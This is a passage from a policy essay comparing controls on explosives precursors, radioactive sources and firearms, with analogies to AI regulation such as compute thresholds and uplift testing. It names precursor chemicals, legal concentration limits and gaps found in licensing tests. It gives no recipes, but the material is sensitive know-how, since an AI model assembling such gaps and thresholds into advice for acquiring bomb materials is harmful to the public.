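Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, who lived near Seattle and shared these views, with supplying ammonium nitrate. According to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Park sent Bartkus about 180 pounds in January and, days before the attack, paid for another 90 pounds. He had bought the chemical online in several transactions since October 2022, according to Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested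 these allegations. Investigators could not establish conclusively that the bomb contained ammonium nitrate, although their analysis of the site did not rule it out.

Even so, the 2011 rule was meant for purchases like these, which totaled far more than 25 pounds and were made by a private individual. Under the rule, Park would have had to register, give a reason for buying and prove his identity to every seller. This might not have stopped him, because the main test was the terrorist watchlist, and nothing in the published allegations suggests that Park was on it. His relatives told investigators that he had made "pro-mortalist" statements since high school, but a fertilizer dealer would not have known that.

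The rule could also have helped less directly. A city dweller with no farm would have needed a plausible reason for buying fertilizer repeatedly over two and a half years, and a seller who doubted it could have refused the sale and called the police. Park might also have decided not to put his name on a federal register. Giving the material to an unregistered friend would probably have been illegal, since the statute treats anyone who transfers ownership as a supplier, but no seller would have seen it happen. Diversion after a lawful sale is as hard to catch with fertilizer as it was with dynamite.

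Records from an AI chat application also show that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions three days before Park came to stay in January. Neither the Department of Justice nor Ding and colleagues describe the answers, so it is unclear whether the program refused, repeated what was already in print or gave Bartkus something new. The conversation may have made little difference, because Park allegedly had his own written notes on explosives and had been buying ammonium nitrate for more than two years. The case does show that a bomber treated a chatbot as an ordinary place to look for help at a time when ammonium nitrate was on open sale.

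### A shrinking market

The largest change since 1995 is that American farmers now use much less ammonium nitrate and rely mostly on urea and liquid nitrogen fertilizers, though no federal rule required this. Many dealers stopped stocking ammonium nitrate. Some worried about liability and insurance or did not want the paperwork that came with CFATS, and price and convenience also mattered. It is hard to say how much of the decline came from security policy, but it left fewer places where a bomber could buy ammonium nitrate and made a stranger asking for it more conspicuous.

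Vigilant sellers have had at least one clear success. In February 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina reported a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. The FBI found that he was planning a bombing, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The ammonium nitrate rule would not have covered the chemical he ordered. The supplier reported the order voluntarily, and a less attentive one might have shipped it.

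The United States has never had a working federal system of tiered access for buyers of ammonium nitrate. It had a partial one for stockpiles, which lasted 16 years, and it still has a patchwork of state rules. The country has not had another attack like the Oklahoma City bombing, but such attacks were extremely rare before 1995 too, and registration cannot be the reason because it never began.

The obstacles were not mainly technical. Anyone who didn't steal the fertilizer had to get it from a seller, so sales could serve as a control point, and the dealers' own association was willing to use it. Leaks past the controls would have been as tolerable as they were with dynamite. DHS still had no rule after 18 years, although it had a design, a cost estimate and an order from Congress.

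## Concentration limits and suspicious-sale reports in the European Union

The European Union has a working law of the kind that the United States ordered in 2007 and never finished. Its first rules on explosives precursors, Regulation 98/2013, applied from September 2014. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) replaced them in February 2021 and is the current version. Many precursors, unlike dynamite, are good enough for most households in a weak form, so the Regulation sets its main limits by concentration.

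The EU regulation covers 18 chemicals. Nine, including the acetone in many nail varnish removers, are "reportable": anyone may buy them at any strength, but sellers must report suspicious orders. The other nine are "restricted", and the public may buy them freely only up to a set strength. For four of these, a country may license private buyers to go up to a second, higher limit. No private person may have the chemical above that limit. Businesses and farmers may buy any strength they need for their work.

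| Restricted chemical | Anyone may buy up to | With a licence, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric acid | 3% | 10% |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 12% | 35% |
| Sulphuric acid | 15% | 40% |
| Nitromethane | 16% | 100% |
| Ammonium nitrate | 45.7% (16% nitrogen) | No licences |
| Four chlorate and perchlorate salts | 40% | No licences |

All percentages are by weight. The lawmakers chose controls for each chemical by considering how great a threat it posed, how much of it people traded, and whether some concentration of it would still do its ordinary job but be "significantly less likely" to end up in a bomb. The third test is for separability, and the table shows how much that varies between chemicals. Licence holders can buy undiluted nitromethane, which hobbyists burn in model aircraft engines, so control above 16% depends entirely on judging the applicant. The lawmakers decided that the public had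 no legitimate use for concentrated chlorates and perchlorates, so nobody has to judge applicants for those.

### Buying hydrogen peroxide

Hydrogen peroxide is a common antiseptic and bleach, and a householder can buy it at any strength up to and including 12%. The shop doesn't have to ask for a name, but it must report the sale if it seems suspicious, because the reporting duty applies at every strength. The only exempt products are mixtures of more than five ingredients in which each listed chemical makes up less than 1%.

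Whether the householder can buy a 30% solution to bleach old furniture depends on the country. The European Commission's web page *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists a ban on private purchases above the lower limits in 16 of the 27 member states, including France, Italy and Poland. A householder in Paris can therefore buy at most a 12% solution. Eight other states issue licences, though not always for all four chemicals that the Regulation allows. Portugal licenses one, Slovakia three and Sweden all four. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain only name the national law.

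In Stockholm the householder can apply for a licence. The authority must consider whether the applicant really needs the chemical and for what, whether a weaker solution or another product would work as well, and how the applicant will store it. It must also check the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. Other EU countries have ten working days to answer a request for records. The authority must refuse a licence if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts three years at most, the fee cannot exceed the cost of processing the application, and rejected applicants can appeal.

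At every purchase, the seller must check the buyer's identity document and licence, and write the amount sold on the licence so that the next seller can see how much the person has already bought. This record matters because the Regulation sets no limit on quantity, unlike Britain's 1875 Act, which limited gunpowder by the pound. If a significant amount disappears from the householder's shed, the householder must report it within 24 hours. No authority in the EU can license a 50% solution, even if the job needs one.

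A furniture restorer can buy the 50% solution for the workshop without a licence. The seller asks for the identity of the person placing the order, the firm's trade, name and address, its tax or company number if it has one, and the intended use. The Regulation provides a template, a signed "customer's statement" in which the buyer lists each product, its amount and its strength. The buyer also promises to pass the chemical on only to customers who make a similar declaration. The seller must then assess whether the intended use fits the firm's trade and keep the information for 18 months. One check covers similar orders for a year.

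The exemption depends on the purpose of the purchase. A professional restorer who bleaches a table at home as a hobby counts as a member of the general public and needs a licence. The same applies to a shop assistant who sells the chemicals at work and wants them for use at home. But the seller normally sees only a company number and a plausible use, and can't tell where the bottle will go.

### Reporting suspicious buyers

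Sellers must report a purchase or attempted purchase when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the chemical is meant for an illegal explosive. The warning signs listed in the Regulation include a customer who is vague about the intended use or can't explain it plausibly, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on an unusual payment method, such as a large amount of cash. The seller must notify a national contact point, which has to be available day and night, within 24 hours of deciding that the transaction is suspicious. Thefts and significant losses must be reported within 24 hours of the owner noticing them.

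A seller may refuse a suspicious order but doesn't have to. A completed sale may give the police an address and a delivery to follow, while a refused customer may go to a shop with a less attentive assistant. The weak part of the reporting duty is its deadline, which starts to run only when somebody becomes suspicious. Inspectors can prove that a shop never gave its staff the training the Regulation requires much more easily than they can prove that an assistant should have suspected a particular customer.

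Online marketplaces connect buyers and sellers without selling anything themselves, and the lawmakers did not make them check licences. A marketplace must tell its sellers about the rules and help them comply, for example with a tool for verifying licences. It must also detect and report suspicious transactions, just as a shop must. The Regulation does not impose a general duty to monitor users, and a marketplace with reasonable detection procedures is not liable for a transaction that they miss. This leaves licence checks to the seller, which is probably sensible when the seller is a chemical company with trained staff. It is less reassuring when the seller is a private individual, although private supply is illegal too, since the Regulation counts any transfer to the public as a sale, even a free one.

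### Why the first Regulation did not last

Regulation 98/2013 already restricted certain chemicals, set concentration limits and required reports of suspicious transactions. But it let each country choose whether to ban private purchases, license them or, in some cases, only register them. For several years, all three approaches were in use in Europe at the same time. The National Academies later set out roughly the same options for the United States.

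The resulting patchwork of rules hindered trade between member states and, according to the 2019 Regulation's preamble, did not adequately stop criminals from getting precursors. When the European Commission proposed a replacement in April 2018, it also said that some countries did not carry out checks systematically and that some duties were unclear, including the duty to pass information down the supply chain. A shop might therefore not know that a product it sold contained a restricted chemical, even if its wholesaler did.

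Terrorist attacks made the matter more urgent. The Commission cites attacks with homemade explosives in Paris (2015), Brussels (2016), Manchester and Parsons Green in London (both 2017), and Lyon (2019). All of them happened after the first Regulation had come into force, so it was possible to get around the controls, but a list of attacks can't show how often the controls worked. Stricter limits could also have prevented much more harm in some of these attacks than in others, since in Paris gunmen killed most of the 130 victims.

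The 2019 Regulation dropped the registration option and added the second limit, above which a country can't license anyone. It also ended licences for potassium chlorate, potassium perchlorate, sodium chlorate and sodium perchlorate. Private owners had until February 2022 to use up or get rid of what they had bought legally. EUbusiness, an EU news site, highlighted the compulsory security screening of licence applicants and the addition of sulphuric acid and ammonium nitrate to the restricted list. The EU's general chemicals law had already limited sales of ammonium nitrate to the public, and the new Regulation took over that limit.

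The new law narrowed the differences between countries but didn't remove them. Each country may still choose between a ban and licences, and doesn't have to recognise licences issued by other countries. A hobbyist's access therefore still depends on which country they live in.

The Regulation is easier to update than a statute because the Commission can change the limits or add a reportable chemical without new legislation, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. A member state that discovers a new danger can also restrict a chemical on its own while the Commission reviews the decision. The Commission added three chemicals to the reportable list in 2016 under the old law. Between July 2019 and October 2023 it considered others but changed nothing, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023).

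### A customer with a farm

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, killed eight people with a fertilizer bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then killed 69 more in a shooting at a youth camp. He had registered a farming company and rented a farm, and he bought several tonnes of fertilizer from an agricultural supplier, as a farmer would.

Norway is outside the EU but applies its rules on precursors, and it now bans private purchases above the limits. That ban would not have applied to an order placed by a farm. Under the present Regulation, the supplier would have asked Breivik for identification, a company number, an address and the intended use. He could have supplied all of them, and the use matched his trade. A small or new farm would not have disqualified him, because the Regulation counts farming as professional even if it is part-time, and regardless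 of the area of land. An alert supplier might have noticed that an order was unusually large for the farm, but the Regulation does not require anyone to compare the order with the land or to visit the farm.

The Regulation puts a hobbyist who wants a litre of strong peroxide through a criminal record check, while someone ordering tonnes of fertilizer for a newly registered farm faces only questions about the business. The rules differ because farms and factories buy these chemicals constantly and vetting them all would be slow and expensive, whereas few private people need the strong forms. But the exemption covers by far the largest quantities, and a patient attacker can qualify for it by setting up a business. A criminal record check would probably not have stopped Breivik anyway, as he had no serious convictions. AI developers who loosen a model's safeguards for people who present themselves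 as security professionals have a similar problem.

Norwegian authorities also had a warning. In late 2010, as part of an international project to track precursors, the customs service gave the police security service a list of people who had bought chemicals abroad. Breivik was on the list because of a purchase worth about 120 kroner (about $20). Small, legal purchases like this are weak evidence against any one buyer. The security service did not follow up on the purchase before the attack. An official inquiry concluded in 2012 that the service could have become aware of him in time with better working methods, but found no grounds for saying that it could and should have prevented the attack.

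Bomb-making purchases are so rare that most reports of suspicious sales are likely to be false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that Europeans buy listed chemicals 10 million times a year and ten of those purchases are for bombs. If sellers spot half of the ten and wrongly suspect only one in a thousand of the rest, the police get about 10,000 reports, five of which concern bombs. If sellers wrongly suspected twice as many buyers, they might catch a few more bombers, but they would also send the police another 10,000 reports. The reports are much more useful when the police can match them with other information, such as a threat or an earlier purchase under the same name.

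### How well it works

Since 2022 every member state has had to send the Commission yearly figures on suspicious transactions, losses and thefts, licence applications, licences issued, the most common reasons for refusal, and inspections. The Regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the totals, so the public cannot routinely use them to judge the scheme.

Even complete figures would be hard to interpret. A rise in reports could mean more bombers, better-trained shop staff or more false alarms. If a country issues few licences, its hobbyists may be managing with weak solutions, may have given up, or may be buying from sellers who don't check for a licence. A refused applicant is more likely to be someone with a poor justification for wanting strong acid than a terrorist, since a terrorist has good reason not to apply. The number of inspections is little guide to whether a shop would sell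 to a customer without a licence. Test purchases would test this directly, but the reporting duty doesn't require them.

None of these figures can be used to measure how many attacks the rules prevented because, as with the American watchlist checks, people deterred by the rules leave no record. Crediting the reporting system with foiling a plot would require knowing whether police were already watching the plotter and whether the bomb would have worked, even if police call the case a success for the system.

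The evidence on what attackers do is mixed. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2022 that homemade explosives were still the preferred weapon of jihadist terrorists. It also found that use of TATP, the best-known of these explosives, had continued to fall, while cruder mixtures made from bought chemicals were becoming more common. This would be expected if the limits made TATP harder to produce and some attackers switched to the cruder mixtures. Some of the chemicals in those mixtures are on the reportable list, so anyone may buy them. But a change in the instructions circulating online could have had the same effect, and the trend doesn't show whether total harm went up or down. If attackers moved from a more destructive explosive to a less destructive one, that would be a partial success.

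Fireworks are another possible substitute, and the Regulation does not apply to them. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the European Commission said that an evaluation of the separate fireworks law had found professional fireworks widely accessible to people with no right to buy them. An attacker who could not get a licence for a precursor could therefore look for a finished product under weaker controls.

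The Commission has been working on a revision since at least July 2024, when it asked for evidence on new rules. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a page in a Norwegian database of European law, the revision would correct shortcomings identified by an evaluation, which was unfinished at that point, and might extend to other high-risk chemicals that people could misuse in attacks. The public consultation for the evaluation ran from 31 March to 23 June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, it covered how effective the rules were, what they cost, whether they still fitted the threat, and how they affected fundamental rights.

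The Regulation set 2 February 2026 as the deadline for the evaluation. The European Commission promised a legislative proposal during 2026 in *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), part of its internal security strategy. The February 2026 agenda still described the Regulation as under review. As of early December, the Commission appears to have published neither the evaluation nor the proposal.

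## Quantity tiers for radioactive materials

The European Union limits explosives precursors mainly by concentration, while regulators limit radioactive materials mainly by amount, using the clearest numerical tiers for any hazardous good. Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, factories use them to sterilize medical instruments, and inspectors use them to look for flaws in welds. Most sources are sealed metal capsules no bigger than a fingernail, but some hold trillions of times as much radioactivity as others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, has put them all on one scale.

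### The danger scale

The scale starts with activity (A), the number of atoms in a source that decay each second. One decay per second is a becquerel, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels. A decay in one substance can do far more damage than in another, so the IAEA also gives each substance a danger value (D), the activity that could kill or permanently injure someone if the source were out of control. According to the IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, D accounts for harm both to people close to an unshielded source and to people who take in material that has spread. D is 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and 0.06 TBq for americium-241.

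Dividing A by D gives a ratio that means roughly the same thing for every substance. The IAEA sorts sources into five categories by this ratio:

| Category | A/D | Typical uses | Contact that could cause permanent injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Radiotherapy machines, large sterilizers | Minutes |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Industrial radiography | Hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Some industrial gauges, instruments for oil wells | Days to weeks |
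| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone density scanners, static eliminators | Unlikely to injure |
| 5 | Below 0.01, down to an exempt amount | Some laboratory analysers, eye implants for cancer | Unlikely to injure |

A household smoke detector contains about 37,000 becquerels of americium-241. Dividing that by D, which is 60 billion becquerels, gives a ratio of about six ten-millionths, so roughly 1.6 million detectors would add up to D.

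The worst accident of this kind involved a source at the other end of the scale, with an activity of about 51 TBq and a ratio of about 500. In September 1987, two scrap collectors took the caesium source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, and sold it to a scrapyard. The owner liked the glowing powder inside and shared it with friends and relatives. Sixteen days after the theft, a physicist with a borrowed detector found out what it was. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

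On that ratio alone, the Goiânia source would belong in category 2. But the IAEA puts radiotherapy machines of this type in category 1, because it also considers the form of the material, how people use the source and what has gone wrong before. It admits that these adjustments are subjective and that the category boundaries also rest on judgement.

### The American ladder

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares licensing with the states. Indiana became the 41st state to take over most of this work on 30 September 2026, according to *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials* (gHale, 2026).

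The lowest tier covers exempt products. Homeowners have been able to use smoke detectors without a licence since 1969, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors*, but manufacturers and distributors need one and must show that their products are safe. This regulates companies, which inspectors can visit, rather than millions of households. The NRC has little concern about disposal, and a 1979 analysis found that Americans could safely throw 10 million detectors a year in the trash.

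The next tier is the general licence, which covers items such as certain measuring devices. The regulation grants it to anyone who meets the conditions, so the user doesn't have to apply. For larger or riskier sources, the user needs a specific licence, which requires an application, a review and fees. Applying to the NRC for a licence to use sources in oil wells costs $4,800, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Officials must visit any applicant they don't already know.

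Categories 1 and 2 carry extra security rules, which the NRC introduced after the attacks of September 2001. Staff who handle the material unescorted must pass a background check with fingerprints, and the licence holder must plan with the local police how to respond to an attempted theft. Before each transfer, the sender must confirm with the regulator that the recipient is allowed to have the material. About 11,000 such transfers take place each year.

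The NRC also tracks these sources individually. An NRC (2006) rule requires manufacturers to give each source a serial number. Licence holders must report when they make, transfer, receive or dispose of a source, and check their stock against the national record once a year. According to the NRC, the system tracks more than 76,000 sources belonging to about 1,400 licence holders. The United States has around 20,000 licences for radioactive material, so the most demanding rules affect a small minority of users.

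Without a rule for adding up sources, a company could avoid the higher tiers by keeping many small ones. The IAEA's answer is to add the ratios:

Total A/D = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + A₃/D₃ + …

Suppose a storeroom holds 0.3 TBq of americium-241, with a ratio of 5, and 0.6 TBq of caesium-137, with a ratio of 6. Each source alone is in category 3, but their combined ratio is 11, so the storeroom needs category 2 security. American regulators add ratios in the same way but use their own thresholds. The NRC's *Appendix A to Part 37* calls this method the "sum of fractions". Regulators count sources together if someone could reach them all by breaking through one barrier, such as a locked storeroom door, according to guidance from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS).

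### Three undercover tests

The sum covers only what one holder keeps in one place. The national tracking system leaves out category 3 sources, so it cannot show whether someone is accumulating them in several places. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested this part of the regime three times by posing as a buyer.

The 2007 test examined whether a company that existed only on paper could get a licence. GAO applied to the NRC and to one state. The state's licensing officer said she would visit first, which ended that attempt, but the NRC sent a licence within four weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Lapses exposed at the NRC*. Suppliers then agreed to sell the investigators devices containing just over 1.6 curies of americium-241 in total, though GAO bought nothing. That is about 0.06 TBq, or one D. (World Nuclear News gives it as 59.2 TBq, a slip that would put it almost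 in category 1.)

The NRC suspended licensing on 1 June 2007 and resumed with stricter guidance, which generally required a visit or meeting before any new licence, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007). The NRC also played down the danger, saying in a statement (2007) that a bomb made from these devices would expose people to about as much radiation as a CAT scan of the chest and stomach.

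The second test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), examined whether the visits worked. GAO set up three fictitious companies in empty rented premises, and each applied for a category 3 licence. Officials turned down two after visiting. The third got its licence, and sellers then promised it enough material, in total, to reach category 2. The NRC wrote to the states about the importance of these checks and gave extra training. In 2019 it made visits compulsory for all unknown applicants and added questions about security.

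In 2022 GAO tested sellers by placing orders with forged licences. Two sellers accepted orders for category 3 amounts, and a third spotted the forgery. GAO refused the deliveries, and the material went back to the sellers, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). The obvious remedy was to make sellers of category 3 material check licences with the regulator, as they already do for categories 1 and 2. NRC staff drafted such a rule, but it lapsed in March 2024 when the commissioners split 2–2.

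Eight attempts in three different tests are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that visits by officials stopped most of the false applicants, including the one in 2007 that faced only the prospect of a visit. They also show that a licence offers little protection if the seller can't tell whether it is genuine. Neither problem has been shown in the top two categories, which GAO did not try to buy directly.

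### Which harms count

The deadlock over category 3 stems from a disagreement about what the danger value should measure. D covers death and injury. The IAEA deliberately left out cleanup costs because they vary so much between countries. The NRC also bases its security rules on deaths and other health effects. But a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, could do much of its damage by making a district unusable. GAO says a category 3 amount could cause billions of dollars in losses this way. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which protects nuclear material, and an office of the Department of Homeland Security both give such losses great weight, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), and pay for security at sites where the NRC requires less.

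GAO has the better argument about deliberate attacks. A scale that counts only injured people leaves out most of the consequences of the Goiânia accident. Although nobody there intended harm, the authorities had to demolish houses and dig up soil, and more than 100,000 people came to be checked for contamination.

American policy is nevertheless moving towards lighter rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations, and in April 2026 the agency proposed to relax security for categories 1 and 2. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would require licence holders to consult the local police every three years instead of every year, and would no longer require them to confirm each week that category 2 material was still there. The NRC argues that people who use a source every day would notice if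 it vanished. This argument is convincing for a radiography firm but less so for a licence holder that keeps a source in storage.

The proposal would also end the repeat background checks that staff undergo every ten years. According to the NRC, no licence holder has withdrawn anyone's access because of a repeat check since these checks began in 2013. Few security rules have evidence this good, although, like the watchlist figures, it leaves out anyone the checks deterred. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors.

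A second proposal, from May 2026, would change the lower tiers. *Material Changes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that users of some gauges, laboratory equipment and medical sources could replace their specific licences with a new kind of general licence that comes with registration, fees and inspections. Companies that distribute smoke detectors would keep records but stop sending the NRC annual reports, which the agency seldom used.

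Neither proposal would make sellers verify category 3 licences. A bill in Congress would, but it had not advanced by February 2026. The NRC plans to make licences harder to forge and expects to finish testing the new anti-forgery features in early 2027. In June 2026, GAO told the NRC's chairman that the agency had carried out none of GAO's priority recommendations in the past year (*GAO's Priority Open Recommendations (2026)*).

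### Why amounts work here

Despite these gaps, the basic design is sound. The possible harm rises with a quantity that instruments can measure. The largest sterilizer on the IAEA's list has a ratio of activity to the dangerous amount of 19 million, about 30 trillion times that of a smoke detector. A regulator could misplace a boundary by a factor of ten without putting the two in the same tier. Separability is also high, since a smoke detector works with a speck of americium and nobody needs a dangerous amount at home.

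Radioactive materials are easier to control than model weights, both at production and after they are lost or stolen. Making them in quantity takes a reactor or a particle accelerator, so there are few producers to supervise. Detectors at ports and scrapyards can often pick up radiation from lost sources. A stolen source also weakens as it decays and, unlike model weights, cannot be copied.

### Is there a danger value for AI?

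Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest equivalent in AI regulation to a radioactive source's activity. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute has the advantages that a developer can estimate it before training begins and that only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

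But compute is like A without D. It measures the number of operations, not how dangerous each one is, and a small model trained on biological data might be more useful to a poisoner than a huge one trained to write advertisements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI attempted a rough conversion. It required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Nobody had injury data to calculate that factor of a thousand from, whereas the IAEA could draw on decades of radiation accidents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

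The conversion would also keep changing. A terabecquerel of caesium is as dangerous today as it was in 1987, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years, far below the European threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model's own compute then greatly understates what went into it. After training, users can make a model more capable by giving it more time to work on a problem or connecting it to other software.

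The sum of fractions has no equivalent for training compute, because ten models each trained with a tenth of the threshold compute are not equivalent to one model trained at the threshold. But a thousand copies of one model working together may achieve things that a single copy can't, even though the model's training compute is the same.

Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, are closer to what matters and can reveal a small model with a dangerous speciality, but they are still weak measures of harm. Scoring 80% on a biology test doesn't make a model twice as dangerous as one that scores 40%. The difference might be irrelevant if both models fail at the same essential step, but it could be decisive if only one gets past it. A model may also score high because the questions were in its training data, or low because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it.

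A true counterpart to D would measure how much a model raises a person's chance of causing mass harm, compared with using only books, search engines and other available tools. Researchers can approximate this by giving similar tasks to volunteers with and without the model, but they have to use harmless substitutes for the real task, and the results depend on who the volunteers are and how long they get.

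Compute could still provide a first ranking of models, as the ratio does for radioactive sources in the IAEA's system, where regulators adjust the ranking when they know more about a source. A rule could require developers to test any model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities before release. Using the same threshold to decide who may have a model would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict some large, harmless models and leave some small, dangerous ones open to everyone.

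## Checking the buyer: firearms

Regulators can rank radioactive sources by how much material they hold, but the number of guns someone owns is a poor guide to danger. A person with one rifle can commit a massacre, while a collector with forty may never hurt anyone. American federal law therefore sorts guns by type and requires checks on buyers. The United States is the best place to study whether such checks work because its civilians own roughly 400 million guns, its states have changed their laws at different times, and it has enough gun deaths for researchers to compare death rates.

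### The weapon tiers

Congress created the upper tier with the National Firearms Act of 1934, a response to gang violence. The Act put a $200 tax on making or transferring a machine gun, a silencer, or a short-barreled rifle or shotgun, and required owners to register them. The tax would be nearly $5,000 in today's money, but Congress never raised it, so inflation reduced its real value. The bill originally covered handguns too, but Congress dropped them. Oddly, this left pistols in the open tier, though they are easier to hide than the shortened rifles that were restricted because they fit under a coat, and are used in most American gun murders.

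In 1968 Congress added "destructive devices", which include grenades and most guns with a bore above half an inch, such as the tank gun in Noah Smith's example. In 1986 it closed the machine-gun registry to new civilian weapons. Private owners can still trade the roughly 175,000 machine guns registered by then, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

The federal tiers in December 2026 look like this:

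| Weapon | Condition for a private buyer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary handguns, rifles and shotguns | A form and a background check if the seller is a dealer |
| Silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns | The same, plus federal registration in about 15 states |
| Machine guns registered before the 1986 cutoff | Registration, fingerprints, federal approval and a $200 tax |
| Newer machine guns | No private ownership |
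| Destructive devices | Registration, fingerprints, federal approval and a $200 tax |

Silencers and short-barrelled guns needed registration everywhere until this year, when they moved down a tier because of a tax cut. Congress had based the 1934 Act on its power to tax, and the register formally existed to help collect the tax. In 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act cut the tax on them to zero, and gun-rights groups and several states sued, arguing that a register could not support a tax that no longer existed. A federal judge in Texas, James Wesley Hendrix, agreed on 5 August 2026 in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. Bureau of ATF*, as the gun-rights lawyer Halbrook (2026) recounts in *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis*.

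*Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the ruling covered only the plaintiffs, including members of the groups that sued, and that similar cases were still under way in Missouri and Kentucky. Unnamed sources told CBS News that President Trump had ordered the Justice Department not to appeal (*Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*, 2026). On 9 October the department stopped enforcing the registration rule for these weapons nationwide, except in states whose own laws require buyers to go through the federal process. The head of ATF, the federal firearms agency, wanted to avoid a confusing patchwork of rules, according to *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (Durkin Richer, 2026).

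The tier was based on Congress's power to tax, which had little to do with the tier's purpose, and the judge struck it down after Congress changed the tax. The ruling did not depend on how dangerous silencers are or how well registration had worked.

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects a right to keep and bear arms, limits the tiers more directly. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that it protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. The Court distinguished weapons in common use, which governments cannot ban, from "dangerous and unusual" ones, which they can. In 2022 it added that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. Governments can still require licences with objective criteria, and a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's handgun licence in 2024. However, very long waits or high fees could make a licensing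 scheme unconstitutional. American lawmakers therefore cannot put handguns in the upper tier, regardless of how many murders people commit with them. The common-use test also protects a weapon that sells in the millions before anyone regulates it, while one that Congress restricts early stays unusual, so governments can still ban it.

### What a background check can miss

A buyer at a licensed dealer shows identification and fills in a federal form with questions about anything that would bar them from owning a gun, such as a felony conviction. Lying on the form is a crime. The dealer sends the details to the FBI, or in some states to a state agency, which searches criminal and other records and tells the dealer to proceed, wait or refuse. The check normally takes minutes. If the dealer has no answer after three business days, the sale can go ahead, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations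 and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Buyers under 21 may have to wait longer.

The authorities reject only one or two applicants in a hundred. The FBI must destroy its record of an approved buyer within a day, and Congress has banned a central federal register of ordinary gun owners. The dealer keeps the form, so police who find a gun at a crime scene can usually trace it only to its first retail buyer.

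This check places very little burden on an honest buyer. But many dangerous people never face it, because federal law does not require private sellers to run one. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia extend checks to most private handgun sales. In a 2016 federal survey of prisoners who had carried a gun during their offence, only about 10% had got it from a shop or other retail source, and 43% on the street or from the underground market.

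The check also depends on records from other agencies. In 2017 a former airman killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. He had passed the check when he bought his rifle from a dealer, because the Air Force had never sent the FBI his assault conviction. Two years earlier, the man who murdered nine worshippers in Charleston, South Carolina, got his pistol after three business days had passed without an answer from the FBI, which had not found the record that would have barred him.

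In a straw purchase, someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone else. In 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, with two rifles that a neighbour had bought. The neighbour's background check worked as designed, but neither killer had to pass one to get the rifles.

Finally, many attackers have clean records. The gunman who killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017 had bought dozens of guns and passed every check. Dealers must report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, but he bought mostly rifles. A similar rule covers rifles only in the four states that border Mexico. American gun dealers don't have to ask why a buyer wants a gun, whereas EU officials must consider why an applicant needs strong hydrogen peroxide before licensing it.

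### Do permits work better?

Some states go further and require a permit before purchase. The buyer applies, often in person, to the police or another authority, which vets them before they go to a seller. A private seller can then ask to see the permit, and a straw buyer has to deal with that authority rather than a shop assistant.

Connecticut began requiring permits for handguns in 1995. To estimate what would have happened without them, researchers in 2015 built a "synthetic Connecticut", a weighted mix of other states whose gun homicide rates had followed Connecticut's before the law. Over the next ten years, the real state had 40% fewer gun homicides than the synthetic one. The estimate's weak point was that Rhode Island made up 72% of the mix, as Reason magazine pointed out. *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?* (VerBruggen 2015) argued that an unusual crime spike in Rhode Island was driving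 the result.

The criticism was fair, and later work found a smaller reduction. A 2020 study that followed Connecticut until 2017 estimated it at 28%, according to *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a 2022 review by Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues.

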